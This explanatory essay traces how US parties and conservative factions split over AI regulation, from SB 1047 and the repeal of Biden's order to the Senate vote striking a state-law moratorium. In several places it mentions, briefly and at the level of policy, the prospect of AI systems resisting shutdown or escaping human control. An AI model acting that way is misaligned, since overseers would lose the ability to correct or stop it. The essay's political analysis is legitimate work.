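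In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot gave critics of "woke AI" an example when it drew America's founders as Black and put people of colour in Nazi-era German uniforms. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people and explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people without allowing for cases where that made no sense. Biden's order did not require this, but the critics' complaint had some substance. The methods that stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a weapon can also shape how it depicts history, and a handful of companies decide how to use them. Someone who distrusts those companies has reason to ask whose values an "aligned" system would follow.

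In July 2024, Republicans put the promise to repeal Biden's executive order on AI into their party platform. They called the order "dangerous" and complained that it "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". They said they would instead support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The plank did not mention the risk of losing control of AI.

The platform also did not mention Section 230, which Trump had tried to repeal as president, or antitrust action against the technology giants, according to a Washington Post report. The report is quoted in *Project 2025 and RNC platform* (2024), a compilation by Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against the large technology companies. Hawley cared about both Section 230 and antitrust. By the summer of 2024, the party's written policy on technology was closer to what investors wanted than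 to what he wanted.

### The tech right joins Trump

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* two weeks before Biden signed the order. He argued that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, which he called a form of murder. He also listed "existential risk" as an enemy idea, alongside sustainability, tech ethics, social responsibility, and trust and safety. Andreessen had thus grouped catastrophic risk with progressive corporate policy before Biden's order covered both catastrophic risk and racial equity.

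The manifesto did not endorse a party. Andreessen had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, and Silicon Valley donors had mostly given to Democrats. In June 2024 David Sacks hosted a fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco home. Elon Musk endorsed Trump on 13 July, within hours of an attempt on Trump's life, and Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz followed three days later. Their reasons included Biden's treatment of cryptocurrency companies, a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains and Biden's AI policy. Trump meanwhile chose J.D. Vance as his running mate. Vance had worked for Peter Thiel's investment business, and Thiel had backed his 2022 Senate campaign with about $15 million.

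Trump promised to repeal the AI order seven months before Musk, Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed him, so their endorsements cannot have prompted the promise. The promise more likely helped attract the investors, who then gained influence over how he carried it out. The industry did not unite behind Trump. Other prominent investors, including Reid Hoffman and Vinod Khosla, backed Kamala Harris, and in October Horowitz told his staff that he would give money to support her too.

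In December 2024 Trump named Sacks his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Investors in both technologies had quarrelled with Biden's regulators, and Sacks would now speak for both groups in the White House.

### California's SB 1047

In California, meanwhile, an AI safety bill had divided Democrats. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 to prevent catastrophes from models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn off any model they directly controlled, according to Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held them liable if such a model caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The bill would also have placed duties on companies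 that sell computing power for training and created a state Board of Frontier Models.

The bill's requirement to keep a working off switch directly addressed loss of control, and the bill did not cover biased algorithms or political speech. It therefore comes close to a test of views on AI safety alone, without the other issues Biden had combined with it.

The bill's supporters were a mixed group. One sponsor was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the group that had organised the extinction statement. Musk backed the bill six weeks after endorsing Trump, even though his AI company, xAI, would have had to comply with it. He called the decision "a tough call", KQED reported. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

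OpenAI opposed the bill. It suggested that firms would leave California and argued that Congress should regulate AI to avoid a patchwork of state rules, Fortune (2024) reported. Wiener called the first point a "tired argument", since the bill would apply to any company serving Californians, wherever it was based. The second point was consistent with Altman's testimony the year before, but Congress had still not passed a law. The state's business lobby, CalChamber (2024), agreed that promoting AI safety was "critical" but thought this bill would stifle innovation. Andreessen's firm also campaigned against the bill.

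Prominent Democrats also opposed the bill. Eight California Democrats in Congress asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. Pelosi, who had told Magaziner how important AI was, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Politico reported that Wiener might one day run against Pelosi's daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. Pelosi denied that this had influenced her and said she was thinking of California's position as the birthplace of AI.

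Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) he pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He mainly objected that Wiener had chosen which models to regulate by their size and cost. He argued that small, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so a law that covered only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored where a system was used and would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model.

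Newsom's first objection is a reason to regulate more models. His second would make sense for a law on hiring software or medical advice, where the danger depends on the use. It applies poorly to loss of control, because a system capable enough to resist a shutdown might do so in any use, or even before it was deployed. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener that relies mostly on disclosure. Like the 2024 bill, it singles out models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold alone was probably not why he vetoed the earlier bill. Liability and the industry's opposition seem more likely reasons.

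Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and rejected the view that California should not regulate threats to national security. He had also signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the previous month, including some of the country's toughest laws against election deepfakes, according to ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*. Democrats in California were willing to regulate AI, but many of them balked at this rule on local companies. Since Democrats controlled both the legislature and the governor's office, the episode is much weaker evidence about Republicans.

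### Repeal and the Paris speech

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It was the fifty-ninth item on a list of Biden's actions that he cancelled in one general order (section 2(ggg), according to CounselStack). The revocation ended both the reporting duty and the equity provisions. Three days later Trump signed his own AI order, which instructed his science adviser, his national security adviser and his "Special Advisor for AI and Crypto", Sacks, to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order, according to Federal Register (2025).

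Vance gave the best-known statement of the new policy on 11 February at an international AI summit in Paris. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he said, adding that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The Journal reported that he also criticised the Biden administration's caution and mocked a speech Harris had given at an earlier summit. The United States then declined to join more than 60 countries, including China, in signing a declaration on safe and inclusive AI (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the*). Britain's Labour government did not sign either.

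The full speech was less one-sided than those lines. According to *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit* (2025), posted online by the programmer lmmx, Vance argued that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should check whether the rules would protect the public or the company. He cited the Gemini pictures as evidence of political bias, promised American workers a say in AI policy, and conceded near the end that some safety concerns were still valid. His argument about dominant companies has some force, because OpenAI had asked for licensing in 2023, but it applies less well to SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed.

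### Regulation or coalition?

The simplest explanation for the split is that Republicans and Democrats disagree about regulating business, including AI companies. On this view, people of all politics could sign a sentence about extinction in 2023 because it imposed no rules on anyone, and disagreement would begin once somebody proposed rules that companies had to obey. Republicans in Congress describe their own position this way. Troy Downing of Montana told NOTUS that Democrats want "a heavier hand in regulation", while he wants a more permissive environment. Free-market advocates also objected to regulation. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised Vance's Paris speech for rejecting precautionary, European-style regulation, although its complaints about such rules included limits on speech.

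The burden on business doesn't fully explain the party divide, though. Republicans campaigned against Biden's order, which only made companies file reports, rather than Hawley's stricter framework, which would have made them get a licence. Part of the reason is that the order was in force, while the framework was a document on two senators' websites. But the Republican platform also gave "Radical Leftwing ideas" as much space as the harm to innovation, and Trump promised to ban AI censorship, which would itself be a rule about what AI may do. Nor does the burden on business explain well why Pelosi opposed SB 1047 or why Musk supported it.

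The rival explanation is that each party took its position from its allies and from the other issues tied to AI safety. Most Republicans encountered AI safety through a Biden executive order that also covered racial equity, and through a movement whose largest donors gave to Democrats. At the same time, investors who wanted fast AI development were joining Trump's coalition. This explains the Republican platform's language and why it omitted Section 230. It may also explain some of the Democrats' later hostility to AI. Brian Chen of Data & Society, a research institute, told NOTUS that technology leaders had made themselves "very easy enemies" for Democrats by attaching themselves to Trump and attending his inauguration.

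Coalition ties do not explain why the coalitions formed as they did, however. Andreessen and Horowitz backed Trump partly because they expected fewer rules from him, so the old disagreement about regulation had already influenced who joined which side. The coalition theory is also a little too easy to fit to events. California Democrats who opposed SB 1047 were close to the state's technology companies, but if they had supported the bill, the theory could have attributed that to their ties with labour unions and civil rights groups.

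The two explanations probably account for different parts of what happened. The parties' general views on regulation made it likely that Republicans would be the more permissive party. Biden's order and the investors' move to Trump help explain why the split came so soon, and why Republicans talked about ideology and not only cost. If Biden had imposed the reporting requirement on its own, Republicans might still have repealed it, but they would have had to argue that the government should not know what the largest AI companies were building.

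Neither account easily explains Hawley. He belonged to the party that opposed regulation and to the coalition the investors had joined, but he kept demanding strict rules for AI companies after Trump returned to office.

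## Why did part of the American right take up the argument?

Hawley was one of many religious and populist conservatives who turned against the AI industry in 2025. Some accept the whole argument that people could lose control of AI. More share its conclusion that government should restrain the companies, but reach it from beliefs about God, work, children and power that they held long before ChatGPT.

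### Three camps

In August 2026 The American Conservative, in *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, divided conservatives into sceptics, techno-optimists and a large group in between.

The sceptics mostly come from the religious and populist right. The magazine counts Hawley among them, along with Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah. They want to limit the building of data centres and children's access to chatbots. They are vaguer about jobs, since Republicans are uncomfortable telling businesses whom to employ. Brad Littlejohn, an adviser to the Alliance for a Better Future, a socially conservative group, compared AI to a runaway train whose builders cannot say where it is going.

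The techno-optimists, or tech right, include Sacks and Andreessen. They want federal preemption of state AI laws, heavy investment and as few rules as possible, and they think any hesitation could let China dominate the century. They are the smallest camp, but they have plenty of money and, even after Sacks left his post as AI adviser, the most influence in the White House.

Most elected Republicans belong to the middle camp. They favour business and growth, dislike regulation, and in many cases know little about AI. (The magazine considers Senator Ted Cruz of Texas one of the camp's more thoughtful members.) They usually side with the techno-optimists but offer the sceptics minor concessions. On data centres, for instance, they ask owners to pay more for electricity but do not back laws restricting construction.

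These are one magazine's impressions, not a count, and some disputes divide people within the same camp. Sacks and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, support selling advanced chips to China, while think tanks that are otherwise friendly to AI oppose it. Five weeks after his Paris speech, Vance called himself "a proud member of both tribes", the populists and the technologists, and said that talk of a conflict between them rested on "a faulty premise", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. But the two groups did come into conflict that summer, when the populists helped to defeat a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the techno-optimists wanted.

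### The sceptics' reasons

Brendan Steinhauser, a former organiser in the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009, now runs the Alliance for Secure AI. He thinks the central issue for the right is "man's place in the cosmos". In *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, he told Woolf that God made people in his image and that they are "not to be superseded by anything else". Joe Allen, who covered AI for Steve Bannon's *War Room* podcast and describes himself as a heterodox Christian, calls the attempt to build a mind greater than the human one "among the most blasphemous endeavors". He says the builders intend to make "a de facto God".

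The effective altruists' case depends on estimates of how likely a disaster is, but neither man needs one. Someone who thinks that building a superior mind is blasphemy will object even if it works perfectly. Not every believer shares this view. A group of Christian ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 asked for AI to go on "accelerating responsibly". One of them, Jeff Grenell, told Woolf that he worries about pastors who let a chatbot write their sermons.

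Catholics can also appeal to *Magnifica humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of teaching) in which Pope Leo XIV warns of the dangers of AI and of technology more generally. The American Conservative reports that the sceptics received it well and that Christian social thought influences many of them. But Hawley and others had taken their positions before the encyclical came out, so its reception is better evidence that they found it congenial than that it persuaded them.

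Protecting children is a more practical reason, and Hawley calls it the "lodestar" for rules on AI. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas and a former school counsellor, told Woolf that companies should not "beta-test on our kids". Hawley gives two examples. In the first, he says, ChatGPT encouraged a troubled teenager to take his own life. If that is right, it was a small-scale failure of alignment, because OpenAI presumably didn't want this to happen. In the second, Meta's internal documents permitted its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children, which better alignment would not prevent because the company had allowed them.

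The sceptics remember what globalisation did to jobs in American factory towns from the 1980s to the 2000s, and they expect AI to do the same faster. Hawley says that driverless vehicles will put the country's 3.5 million truckers out of work, and he mocks the promise of replacement jobs by asking whether people will be sweeping floors in data centres. He also gives work a religious meaning, saying that God gave Adam and Eve a vocation and that a man without work cannot support a family and "is not free".

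Two of the arguments concern national sovereignty. Bannon doubts that the people building AI are loyal to the United States. Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico, compares AI systems to immigrants, who in his telling want Americans' jobs without sharing their values, and asks why conservatives who guard the country's geographical borders neglect its "digital borders". The comparison does convey how quickly a few copies of a program can become millions. But a border policy would not keep these systems out, because American companies are building them at home.

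Bannon calls the danger "technofeudalism", an order in which ordinary people depend on the owners of technology much as peasants once depended on a lord. Conservatives who remember social media companies banning Trump find this easy to believe. This fear is also about who will control AI, and people can hold it without considering whether anyone will control AI at all.

### The National Conservatism Conference

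The sceptics made their case at length at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington in September 2025. About 1,200 people registered, including many who worked in the Trump administration, and Vance had built his reputation partly through speeches at earlier meetings.

Hawley began his speech on 4 September with Gilgamesh, the mythical king who finds a plant that restores youth and loses it to a serpent, to argue that people are "creatures, not deities". Silicon Valley's leaders had not learned this, he said, and were pursuing AI for money but also out of transhumanism, which he traced to the biologist and eugenicist Julian Huxley. In 1957 Huxley wrote that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings", and Hawley stressed the words "a few of us". He argued that transhumanism has no place for the farmer or the construction worker, and so is incompatible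 with a country founded on the worth of the common man.

Gebru and Torres had made nearly the same argument from the left, including the link with eugenics. The argument is awkward for AI safety because transhumanists founded the field's oldest institute. It is also thinly supported, since Hawley named no living transhumanist and an essay from 1957 is weak evidence of what today's executives want.

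His remedies were more specific than his diagnosis:

- Only people should drive cars and trucks, enter into contracts, or advise on critical medical treatment.
- Americans should have property rights in specific forms of data and be able to sue companies that take it, and Congress should repeal Section 230.
- Companies should report each time they replace a worker with a machine.
- The government should inspect all frontier AI systems and enforce technical standards to protect minors.
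- Congress should leave the states free to act first.

Miller spoke on a panel called "AI and the American Soul" and argued that superintelligence would ruin human survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He posted the text online as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (geoffreymiller, 2025). He already belonged to the AI safety community, so his talk is better evidence of how its members approached conservatives than of what conservatives had concluded on their own.

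His section on survival briefly makes the alignment argument, and he puts the chance that superintelligence would wipe out humanity well above 50%. But he had noticed that many listeners find extinction too remote to worry about, so he spent most of the talk on what would happen if the industry got everything it hoped for. He said machines would take every job and leave families on welfare, young people would prefer artificial partners to human ones, and engineers would worship a "sand-god", so called because silicon comes from sand. He wanted governments to shut down superintelligence development worldwide by treaty, and the public to regard it as evil.

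Miller answered the objection that China would build superintelligence anyway by saying that the two countries were racing towards the same cliff, and that once both saw this, neither would have a reason to cheat. This holds if both governments believe that superintelligence cannot be controlled. If either thinks it has a way to control superintelligence, it still gains by building in secret, so the treaty needs inspectors. Miller also claimed that the more people know about AI, the more likely they think disaster is. A reader pointed out that thousands of well-informed people build AI for a living and evidently disagree. Miller then narrowed the claim to people who know about AI *risk*, but their views are weak evidence because people who think the risk is small seldom study it.

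Michael Toscano, of the Family First Technology Initiative, attacked the race with China on different grounds, saying the government was asking Americans to give up "a happier future for your children and grandchildren" to win it. He also suggested that conservatives work with labour unions, an idea that would have sounded heretical at such a gathering a few years earlier.

The main dissenter was Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data software to the military and other government agencies. He told the conference that technology founders were as heroic as America's Founding Fathers. Miller took the microphone and told him that the AI industry had "virtually no ideological overlap with national conservatism". In a later article for Fox News, Sankar called the story about job losses a ploy to attract investors and consolidate power, and argued that AI would make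 American workers 50 times more productive. He had seen manufacturers in the maritime industry use AI to open a third shift. This is decent evidence about today's AI, but it doesn't answer Hawley and Miller's question of whether a more capable system would still need the workers on that shift.

In the closing remarks, Bannon granted that AI "could have tremendous upsides" but called it a bottomless pit, with a downside "that nobody understands and nobody can articulate". He did not want people in Silicon Valley, some of whom talk of belonging to a network more than to a country, "making decisions for the American people".

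### How much of the alignment argument do they accept?

The alignment argument has several steps, and Miller is the only one of the three sceptics who took them all.

| Step | Miller | Hawley | Bannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will become far more capable than people | Accepts it, and expects it soon | Accepts that AI will do many people's jobs | Expects great benefits and an unlimited downside |
| Developers cannot reliably set or check its goals | Accepts it | Does not raise it | Says that nobody understands the downside |
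| Competition leads to reckless development | Accepts it | Blames transhumanism, greed and the will to power | Blames unaccountable people with doubtful loyalties |
| AI with the wrong goals could escape control | Accepts it, and expects extinction | Does not raise it; fears what the owners will do | Leaves the harm undefined |
| What to do | Ban superintelligence by treaty | Inspect frontier AI, reserve jobs for people, protect children | Take the decisions away from Silicon Valley |

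Hawley had heard Bengio and Russell make the argument to his subcommittee two years earlier, but he left it out of this speech. *ICYMI* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025) presents the speech's subject as transhumanism and the interests of working Americans. Hawley fears the AI he describes because it does exactly what its owners want. Solving alignment would make that problem worse, since a perfectly obedient superintelligence would give the "tech barons" more power than an unreliable one.

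For now, these differences do little harm to the alliance, because people who fear extinction and people who fear an oligarchy can both ask the government to inspect powerful systems. But Hawley wants inspections to learn what the companies "plan to build and deploy", while an alignment researcher wants to know what the system might do regardless of those plans, which requires different tests and staff.

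The differences would matter more once either side got some of what it wanted. A law that reserved truck driving for people would please Hawley but still leave a laboratory free to train a system that resists being shut down. If superintelligence were proved safe, most alignment researchers would be satisfied, but Allen would still call it blasphemy and Miller would still expect it to ruin work, marriage and religion.

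### The superintelligence statement

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement that people with any of these views could sign. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that developers can do it "safely and controllably". The institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures. The signers included Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and seven former members of Congress from both parties.

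The two conditions, agreement among scientists and public consent, suit different signatories. Only the first would answer the alignment argument. Requiring public consent gives populists a veto that no laboratory result can remove. Someone with a religious objection can also sign if they assume the public will never consent.

The evangelical signatories came closer to the alignment argument than Hawley had. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Johnnie Moore, who objected to "smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control", and Walter Kim, who warned against building machines "we cannot control". Moore called superintelligence dangerous and immoral, and also unnecessary because narrower tools could cure diseases. Paolo Benanti, the Pope's adviser on AI, also signed, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle,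 Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

The Star's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025) took the support of figures such as Bannon as a possible sign of growing unease on the populist right. Signing takes little effort, so one signature is weak evidence, but seven months later Bannon also signed a letter asking Trump to change course.

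### Humans First

The letter came from Humans First, a group that began with organisers from both left and right. Allen was using the phrase "humans first" for his own views by May 2025. He says he began discussing a group that summer with Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, who run the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that in January 2026 Zhang and a colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated a group in California that became Humans First.

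The group launched publicly in March. Alexander McCoy, a former Marine who had helped organise events for Kamala Harris, led its left wing. Amy Kremer, whom Steinhauser had recommended, led its right wing. She had been a Tea Party leader, had co-founded Women for Trump, and had helped obtain the permit for the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, though she took no part in the attack. Spitfire News counted nine town halls in one month.

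That same month, the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel argued in The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* that the group was a populist front, built by effective altruists because they could not win conservative support for regulation under their own name. He said their real aim was to censor what AI systems produce. Sacks shared an essay by Schachtel that made the same charge and called the group "a censorship power play" in a post that drew more than 21 million views, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. Four months earlier, as Roytburg reported, Sacks had accused the same donors of manufacturing the public's distrust of AI.

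Much of what Schachtel reported about the group's origins is true. Two employees of the Center for AI Safety incorporated Humans First. Jeremy Ornstein, one of its organisers, told NBC that the center had incubated the group and lent it its first money. The center had received more than $10.5 million from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, between November 2022 and early 2024. Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, found that Humans First had not repaid the loan by the summer of 2026. Kremer would not say how large the loan was, and the group did not answer a question about other funders.

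None of these reports documents a direct grant to Humans First from Moskovitz, the donor behind Coefficient Giving. Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) states that "its early funding" came from Open Philanthropy, but "its" could refer to either Humans First or the center. Kremer told the newspaper that Humans First had taken no money from Moskovitz, that he had not given to the center for several years, and that the group was already separate when she joined. Allen told NBC News that he had "not been head-hunted and stooged", and the center announced that the less influence effective altruism had on AI safety, the better.

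Kremer's answer is only partly satisfying. An outstanding loan is a financial tie regardless of whom she has met, and a group that campaigns against big money in politics should be willing to say how much it owes.

Schachtel's larger claim, that donors are dictating the message, has much less evidence to support it. Allen does not believe that AI will bring collective ruin, and he had attacked transhumanism before the group existed. Schachtel concedes that Bannon's and Beck's doubts about AI may well be genuine, and writes that the organisers "didn't build these views. They harvested them." That description fits a coalition at least as well as a deception. He also seems to count any outcome as support for his claim. In March he treated the group's bipartisan membership as evidence of a front. When it gave up that membership in April and became a conservative group with Kremer as chair, The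 Dossier declared itself vindicated.

Kremer said the split happened because left and right speak to their supporters differently and do not trust each other. According to Transformer, the accusations of effective-altruist influence also played a significant part. Allen, who had wanted a movement outside the parties, quit.

On 18 May 2026 Humans First, a new conservative group, published its letter to Trump. More than 60 of his allies signed it, including Bannon, Kremer and Steinhauser. They asked for mandatory testing and government approval of potentially dangerous frontier systems before release. This goes well beyond Biden's order and is close to the licences that Hawley and Blumenthal proposed in 2023. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that even administration officials who favoured testing had backed away from requiring approval.

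The signatories wrote about AI that could help people design biological weapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. These are mainly dangers of misuse, and government testers could look for them without settling whether a system might escape control. Many AI safety groups would welcome the remedy, while the complaint about "unelected elites" is Tea Party language. Schachtel would say that only the packaging had changed. But coalitions usually work this way, and nobody has shown that it took a loan to the group to persuade Bannon.

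### The dispute among AI safety supporters

Miller told fellow supporters of AI safety that most of them leaned left and were ignoring potential allies while Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress. Many thanked him, but Kaj Sotala, who had expected to agree, replied on LessWrong that much of Miller's talk was "demonizing anyone associated with building AI" when it should have looked for common ground. The complaint is fair and practical, because some of the people Miller wanted the public to treat as traitors work on making AI safe.

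Another reader thought it disrespectful for Miller to address religious conservatives as if he shared their fears of atheism and genetic engineering. Miller answered that he is agnostic and has no objection to modest genetic selection, but that transhumanism now overlaps too much with a wish to see machines replace humanity. Some of the religious language in his talk therefore put his concerns in the audience's terms rather than expressing his own beliefs, and they could lose trust in him if they felt he had misled them.

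Other critics doubted that the populist right would be a reliable ally. One argued that Trump's movement follows Trump, so these allies would abandon the cause if he declared AI good, and that a chatbot with right-wing opinions might satisfy most of the rest. He said he would gladly work with the Catholic Church, which he trusted to be consistent. Lenz's finding that voters adopt the positions of politicians they already like gives his worry some support. The May letter is evidence against it, but only for activists. Bannon and Kremer kept their position when the White House disagreed, but their followers might not.

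Some also fear that a broad alliance will push extinction off the agenda. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, McCoy replies that people who talk about jobs and surveillance are describing what they feel now, and that "it doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. In *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?*, Shapira doubts that protests against data centres will lead to action in time. Like McCoy, Steinhauser and his wife Randan, another Republican campaigner, defend the broad alliance. They think such protests build the coalition that will later regulate superintelligence.

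In July 2026, more than 30 people stood in wildfire smoke and heavy rain in Kenilworth, New Jersey, to oppose a data centre, as part of a national day of protest that Humans First had called. They included Democrats, Republicans and people fed up with both parties. Some progressives had written to a local organiser beforehand, worried that Humans First stood for white nationalism and attacks on women's rights. The protesters who spoke to Transformer knew little about the group beyond its name, but they all wanted to stop the data centre.

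## What did the 99 to 1 Senate vote on state AI laws show?

The populist right won its biggest victory over the AI industry before most of this organising began. Early on 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from President Trump's budget bill. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, said the margin reflected how unpopular unregulated AI was in both parties (Gross, *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill*, 2025). That is partly true, but the Senate was much more evenly divided than the vote suggests, and hardly anyone who fought the ban talked about losing control of AI.

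### What the ban would have blocked

Preemption means a federal rule stops states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* traces the power to the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which puts federal law above state law when the two conflict. Congress can preempt state laws by passing a national standard to replace them, but this moratorium did not include one. It would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing any law aimed specifically at AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems.

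The ban would have covered existing laws as well as future ones. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* counted nearly 100 state AI laws in force and nearly 1,000 more proposals pending. California alone could no longer have enforced more than 20 laws from the previous year, according to The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025). General laws that also applied to AI and laws with criminal penalties would have survived.

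House Republicans put the ban in the "One Big Beautiful Bill", which also contained Trump's tax and spending cuts. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214, as IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reported. Members were voting on the whole package, so the result is weak evidence of their views on AI.

Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority but restricts what the bill may contain. To fit those restrictions, Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee turned the ban into a funding condition in June, so that states that regulated AI would lose access to federal broadband money. The broadband grants were popular, which gave some Republican senators a new reason to object, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025).

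### How the ban fell

Opposition grew only after the House vote. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said she had not known about the ban when she voted for the bill and would have voted no if she had. The bill passed by one vote, so her opposition could have defeated it unless Republican leaders had found another yes vote.

Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other Republican governors then wrote to congressional leaders. They praised "President Trump's vision of American AI dominance" but refused to give up their power to protect their citizens. In Texas, state senator Angela Paxton sent an open letter asking the Senate to remove the ban. She told Woolf that the ban would undo a child protection law Texas had just passed, and that the legislature would not meet again for two years.

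Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee led the Republican opposition in the Senate. On 25 June she sent a letter to John Thune, the majority leader, which Josh Hawley and Rand Paul reportedly also signed, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. But over the following weekend she and Cruz agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws, including those protecting children and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which stops people from using AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. According to Brown and O'Brien's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (2025), critics pointed out that even the exempted laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

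Steve Bannon and others complained to Blackburn's office, and on Monday evening she withdrew her support. She said the text could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). She and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, proposed an amendment to delete the ban, and the Senate voted on it after four in the morning.

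Trump could have made this much harder for Blackburn. Cruz said that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement", but the president never said anything specific about the ban in public, according to Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025). Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* reported that Mike Davis, a conservative activist, said he texted Trump advising him to stay neutral while David Sacks, Cruz and others pressed him to support the ban. If Zaller and Lenz are right about how voters follow leaders, Trump's silence mattered a great deal, because Republican voters had no presidential position to adopt and Republican senators could oppose the ban without openly defying him.

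### What the objectors said

| Objection | Who made it |
|---|---|
| States should keep the power to protect their citizens | The 17 governors, Greene |
| The ban would expose children to harm | Paxton, Blackburn, parents whose children had died after online harms |
| Artists would lose control of their voices and work | Blackburn, Hawley |
| AI would threaten jobs | Some Republican dissenters |
| The ban was a gift to large technology companies | Bannon, Davis |
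| People could lose control of AI | None of those named above, as a main reason |

Greene came closest to the last objection when she wrote that "humans are safe for now", according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). But she also celebrated federalism in the same sentence, and her original complaint was about states' rights. Hawley asked NOTUS why a party of individual rights would stop states from protecting people's personal information and artists' songs.

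A blogger who follows AI risk closely wrote in *AI moratorium stripped from BBB* that the opposition seemed to have "essentially nothing to do with the things I worry most about". The governors' argument in particular would have applied equally to a federal ban on state laws about almost any other subject.

The result still mattered for the risk of losing control of AI. If the House's ban had become law, California could not have enforced SB 53, its disclosure law for the largest models. State law was the main route for regulating AI systems that might resist being shut down, and it was kept open by people who had never considered that possibility.

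### Counting the votes before the vote

Hours before the amendment passed, a reporter quoted in *AI moratorium stripped from BBB* counted three likely Republican votes against the ban. If all 47 Democrats had joined them, the Senate would have split 50 to 50. An amendment fails on a tie, so removing the ban from the bill would have taken a fourth Republican vote.

Once Cruz had lost his compromise and the votes he needed, his colleagues had little reason to publicly support an unpopular provision that was about to be removed. Cruz voted to delete it too, and acknowledged that many of them "would prefer not to vote on this matter", according to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*. The one vote against deleting it isn't informative either, because it came from Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the whole budget bill and reportedly voted against every amendment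 on principle.

The senators' earlier positions are a better guide. The Texas Tribune (2025) listed Blackburn, Hawley, Paul and Ron Johnson among the ban's strongest opponents. Susan Collins co-sponsored the amendment, and Kevin Cramer and Rick Scott had expressed concerns. Adding these Republicans to the 47 Democrats gives 51 to 54 senators against the ban, leaving 46 to 49 who might have accepted some version of it. The count is rough because some of the Republicans who stayed quiet probably disliked the ban too. Davis claimed that night that there were more than three. But Thune had expected some version of the ban to survive, and one nearly did.

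Republicans outside Washington opposed the ban more strongly than their senators did. A poll by the conservative Institute for Family Studies found that Americans opposed it by three to one, and Trump voters by two to one, PYMNTS reported. A majority of Republican governors had signed the letter against it. Cruz blamed the defeat on China, Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups", without mentioning these Republican opponents.

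### Preemption by other means

The ban's supporters kept pushing for it after the vote. Within two months, technology companies and investors had pledged $200 million to new super PACs. An attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill also failed, with Hawley, Blackburn and Johnson again opposed (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026).

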